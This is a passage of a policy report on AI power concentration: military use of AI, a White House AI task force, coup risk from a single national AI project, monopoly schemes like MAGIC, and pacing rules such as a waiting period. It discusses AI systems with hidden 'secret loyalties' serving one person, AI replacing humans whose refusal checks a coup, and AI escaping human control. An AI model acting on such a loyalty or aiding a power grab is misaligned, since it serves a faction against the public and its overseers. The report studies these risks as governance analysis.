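The government has a reasonable argument that it, rather than a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, said in an institute statement that a company can decline the government's business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance, which he said was already illegal, or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

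If that is true, Anthropic's two bans would have done little to hinder the military, although the court's examples suggest that they caused some trouble in practice. The more important disagreement is over what "lawful" will cover in future. Officials largely interpret the law for themselves in secret programmes, and AI could make it easy to do things that lawmakers never thought to forbid.

The dispute also shows that when there are several developers, one can refuse the military, but the military can look for another supplier. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, and it could publicise its refusal and sue. But its refusal mainly delayed the military, because other companies were willing to take its place. In a single project, the government would own the models, so there would be no contract to refuse. A researcher who objected could resign, but could not take the work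 to a competitor.

### An intelligence chief and the AI task force

In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a White House task force on AI (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The director coordinates the American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which had asked AI companies to pause some of their cryptography research. The task force adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, with its report expected in early 2027 (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

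This is weak evidence of military capture. Clayton leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Clayton used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has spent most of his career in law and finance. The task force advises the president and does not build anything, and one of its stated aims is to prevent "overregulation". Still, if the government created a single project, the officials already advising on AI would be well placed to design it. Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, which would be among the project's most interested customers.

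### One project and the risk of a coup

Military control would be more dangerous if advanced AI made it possible for a few people to seize power. Coups have needed many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If an illegal plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8%. If AI systems could do the work of 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along would be about 77%.

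Forethought argues that a single project makes this easier. With no competitor, the project has no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders can keep them for themselves. Fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve a particular person. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, partly because a president has limited attention to divide among them. That closeness would matter because a company and a government that are independent can expose or obstruct each other's abuses.

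Forethought suggests several safeguards. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It could require the project to publish what its systems can do and how risky they are, and forbid it from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. In the most limited version, the project would only do safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training, and would then have to share models close to its best with private companies.

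These rules would spread the benefits of the technology, but the officials who wrote them could change them, and the single project would not face the competition that makes ordinary companies sell good products. Forethought's researchers have not seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. Mainly for this reason, they think a merger would probably do more harm than good, although they are very unsure.

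### Would several companies be safer?

Private companies can concentrate power too. If one of them used AI to speed up its own research, it might get so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Its leaders would answer to shareholders rather than voters. Forethought concedes that a merger adds less danger if power would become concentrated anyway. It proposes, among other remedies, making the leader sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap is a little under eleven months of progress, so competitors could stay about that close behind. But enforcing such a rule takes a strong government, which people also fear in a single project.

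Several projects also mean several chances of disaster. In the urn example, merging five projects cut the chance of at least one disaster from 23% to 5%. If a disaster and a coup would be equally bad, a merger would be the safer choice unless it raised the risk of a coup by more than 18 percentage points. If the risk per project were only 1%, that threshold would fall to about 4 points. If the projects would all fail together, merging them would not reduce the chance of disaster, so any increase in the risk of a coup would make a merger the riskier choice.

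People who think AI systems are likely to escape human control therefore have more reason to accept a single project, if they also think separate companies would make different mistakes. Forethought's researchers put the chance of such a disaster below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates, and they acknowledge that a much higher figure could change their conclusion.

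## Could a monopoly be designed to slow AI, and how does it compare with other brakes?

Most advocates of a single American AI project want it to beat China, so any slowing would be a side effect. A few writers have instead proposed a monopoly mainly to hold back dangerous AI, much as the 1946 plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under one international owner. Others want rules that slow AI but leave several companies competing.

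### The Island and the consortium

The investor Ian Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, when he called for a slowdown in April 2023. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) described a thought experiment called the Island. Experts would work on AI far beyond human ability in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Every other attempt to build such AI would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only if they were provably safe. Hogarth did not say who would judge the proof or how governments would find illegal projects.

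His precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has kept the profit motive out of its research for almost 70 years. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive laboratory, but no law stops other countries from building particle colliders. Most don't build them because they are too expensive. The Island would need a ban, because companies are eager to pay for AI.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, worked out a similar idea in more detail. Under an international treaty, MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, for which they suggested 10²⁴ operations. They also considered two thresholds, with audits above the lower and a ban above the higher. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

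Member states would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies, which supply compute to almost all AI developers, to block large training runs. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, so Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring. Members would check one another's enforcement. Later, they would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

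MAGIC would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. MAGIC itself would apparently judge whether it had succeeded, so the plan relies on people who joined a project to build advanced AI being willing to halt it. The policies in *Taking control* (2023) include both MAGIC and a global cap on compute, which would let the consortium do its research without having to race anyone.

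Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this. When Davidson and Hadshar's readers discussed a single global project, one doubted that governments would put more effort into it than into their own secret projects. That reader also expected spies to pass the project's results to hidden data centres. Another thought it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to work together.

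### A project shared among allies

Belfield (2024), of the University of Cambridge, proposed a gradual approach to a monopoly, with four institutions, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. First, each country would require developers to notify the government before their largest training runs, and later to get approval by showing that the run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power stations do. Second, an international agency would check that countries enforced these rules. Third, countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips. Fourth, the United States and its allies would run a joint project with private companies, which would begin as a pilot, gradually absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries.

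Auditors could check compliance by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield thinks AI chips are easier to control than nuclear materials, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each of the nuclear goods on the main international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

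Belfield would raise his threshold over time, while Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's. Belfield's starts at 10²⁶ operations and rises so that the rules affect only a few of the largest developers, which keeps the burden on industry small. MAGIC's would fall to try to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach as better methods let smaller training runs produce it. It also starts so low that GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figure, used twenty times the limit. Slowing AI is not the main purpose of Belfield's project, which he recommends as more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects led by large companies or single states.

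The United States might be able to impose a similar ban at home without a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the president control the distribution of goods and services essential to defence. Without owning any company, the government could therefore send most AI chips to its own project and leave other developers unable to train large models. It is disputed whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

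### Does untargeted delay help?

A monopoly could also slow AI by being badly run. Wentworth would welcome the extra time for safety research, but Davidson objected that bureaucracy would hamper that research too.

How much a slowdown helps depends largely on where the safety work happens. Suppose AI will become dangerous in three years, and until then a single project does 10 units of safety work a year and outsiders do 5, for a total of 45. If bureaucracy halves the speed of everything in the project, AI becomes dangerous after six years. The project still does only 30 units, but outsiders do 30 instead of 15, so the total rises to 60. If a rule slows only the dangerous work by half, the total is 90.

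Secrecy can cancel the gain. If outsiders cannot study the project's models and manage only 2 units a year, the total under bureaucracy is 42, less than with no slowdown. So Wentworth's argument works best for a slow project that lets outsiders see a lot, and a national project racing China would probably not be one.

His argument is also stronger for preparation that takes a fixed amount of time whatever the project does, such as legislatures passing laws or companies replacing vulnerable encryption. Any delay gives them more time, provided that nobody abroad builds the dangerous AI in the meantime.

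### What a monopoly would need in order to hold back

A monopoly meant to slow AI would need a founding law that put restraint first, as the Atomic Energy Commission's put defence first. Hausenloy and colleagues would tell MAGIC to build AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. Managers can easily reinterpret a general instruction like that, so Hastings-Woodhouse adds specific limits on risk, beyond which development must stop, and regular checkpoints that the project can pass only with positive evidence of safety. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to remain free to give up on building AGI quickly, which would be hard if the government had launched the project to win a race.

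Keeping the project out of the defence budget would do little to prevent military capture if the armed forces could get advanced AI nowhere else. Limiting the monopoly to systems above a compute threshold would partly solve this, because the armed forces could still build or buy smaller and narrower systems. International ownership would probably help more, since no country's armed forces could easily direct a laboratory that other countries also owned.

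MAGIC would need outside inspectors even more than most secret projects. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for disclosing classified information, and be barred from similar projects after leaving. These rules are meant to prevent theft, but they would also stop a scientist who objected to a decision from speaking out. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that putting safety research in one place could slow it. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, so that some different approaches could continue in parallel.

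Limits on commercial use address a different failure. A project that depended on sales would, like the British Post Office, hold back only while doing so was profitable. Hogarth would allow no sales until safety was proven. MAGIC would first produce narrow scientific tools, for example for medical research, and share them among its members. But a project with little to sell depends on government money, and yearly budgets could leave all its work, including safety, short of funds. Contributions fixed by treaty for several years would reduce that risk.

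The proposals give less detail on how the monopoly would end. Hogarth, and Hausenloy and colleagues, set conditions for releasing a model, but not for letting other developers back in. If the monopoly's managers decide when the world no longer needs it, they will probably find reasons to continue. A legislature could make the monopoly expire after, say, five years unless lawmakers voted to renew it. However, a sudden end could be dangerous because of what would have built up in the meantime.

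### The rebound

While a monopoly or a cap holds AI back, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods. When the restraint ends, developers can use all of these improvements at once.

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years. Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and methods become twice as efficient, rather than three times as in the earlier calculations. When the ban ends, the same budget buys about 22 times as much effective compute. If effective compute would otherwise have grown 13.5-fold a year, developers can then make about 14 months of ordinary progress in a single step, so the ban has delayed AI by about 22 months.

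The rebound is much larger if companies keep buying chips. If they increase their stock of compute 4.5-fold a year to serve customers, they will have 729 times as much effective compute when the ban ends. That is about two and a half years of progress, so the ban will have delayed AI by less than six months. Safety researchers would still have had three years to study existing models, but they would then have to apply what they learned to a model hundreds of times larger than any they had tested.

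The same improvements weaken the ban while it lasts. After three years, with 22 times as much effective compute per dollar, a forbidden model that would have cost $50 million costs about $2.3 million, so many more people can afford to build it in secret. Safety research could add to the problem. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method that lets a small model match a large one could also make the largest models much more powerful. They propose vetting MAGIC's results before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

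A government could reduce the rebound by lifting the ban in steps. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 leading companies' safety rules required new tests whenever effective compute grew by a factor of two to six, depending on the company. If each new model could use at most four times the effective compute of the last model that passed its tests, developers would need five steps to use a 729-fold increase, and the government could stop them at any step. Limiting the stock of chips would work better, but it would require restricting chip production or sales as well as training.

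### Licences and limits on compute

Licensing could slow AI without creating a monopoly. In Belfield's first stage, several companies compete, but each needs approval for its largest training runs. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post thought rules this strict amounted to centralisation, but Davidson replied that no single project would have sole control of the technology. Licensed companies can still criticise one another or refuse a military contract, and a government can tighten or relax its rules without rebuilding an industry.

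But a licensing authority has to decide whether a model is safe, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Limits on compute avoid the problem, because inspectors can count chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) called for hard caps on the compute used to train and run models, backed by law and by security features built into the chips. A cap on running a model limits how fast it can work after training. Aguirre would also hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, those that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

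Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A cap on compute would stop a large safety experiment as well as a reckless training run, and it would weaken as methods improve unless the government kept lowering it.

### The July letter and Amodei's waiting period

By 2026 many people at the AI companies wanted some way to slow down. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter later had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier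 of automated AI development".

A monopoly would remove competitive pressure by leaving only one company, but a rule binding all companies could also remove it. The letter asks for the means to slow AI, not an immediate slowdown. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, signatory Dean Ball said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate".

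In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. AI companies have long used their models for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, but models might one day design their successors without any human involvement. To keep companies well short of full automation, Amodei (2026) suggested a law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would stop a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

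The waiting period is highly targeted, since a company could still sell the new model or use it for safety research during the wait. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, as well as evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a dangerous model, but only through a defined procedure that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. That would be a clear improvement on the secret model reviews that VandeHei described.

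Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. It also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI would probably be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay to the training run would push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by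 three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress, so their results are not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in these results each extra day of waiting adds less delay.

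Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, as an optimistic case, that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing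 its lead. The two countries had made little progress on cooperation by November 2026, though Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

The main options compare as follows:

| Brake | What it slows | Secrecy | Reversibility | Enforcement | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project without a mandate to hold back | All advanced work at home, including safety research | High | Difficult, because competing companies have lost their staff and chips | Ban on other large training runs | Does not bind China, and may spur it on |
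| International monopoly such as MAGIC | General models above a compute threshold | Very high | Difficult, with a risk of a large rebound | Cloud companies, chip registers and export controls | Binds members and denies chips to others |
| Licensing | Training runs that fail a safety review | Moderate | Fairly easy, because the companies still exist | Safety reviews and audits of data centres | Binds companies at home, and others only through access to chips |
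| Limits on compute | All large training runs, whether dangerous or not | Low | Easy in law, but with a large rebound if chips pile up | Chip counts and features built into chips | Same as licensing |
| Waiting period | Use of new models to improve later ones | Low | Very easy, with little rebound | Evaluators inside companies | Shrinks the American lead by a few months if China does not wait too |

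A waiting period is easy to lift, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. They can find a large training run by its electricity use and chips, but a researcher who asks a new model for advice on designing the next one leaves much less evidence. Evaluators inside the companies would therefore matter more for this rule than for a cap on compute.

### Who gains from the rules?

Any of these rules could protect companies that are already ahead. If a safety review costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue on the review, while a newcomer with $100 million spends 20%. A monopoly is the extreme case, because its members never face a new competitor. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself.

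Belfield answers that a compute threshold leaves small companies alone, and that large ones would spend little on compliance compared with training. This is true until a newcomer tries to catch up with the leaders, which is when its competition would matter most. A waiting period may have the opposite effect, because the company with the best model has the most to lose from not using it. If the rule covered only models that advance the frontier, followers could use theirs immediately and would narrow the gap. If it covered every new model, all companies would wait, and the leader would probably stay ahead.

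The details of Amodei's plan weaken the accusation somewhat. A company seeking protection would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei opposes both. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to slow by trying to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices.
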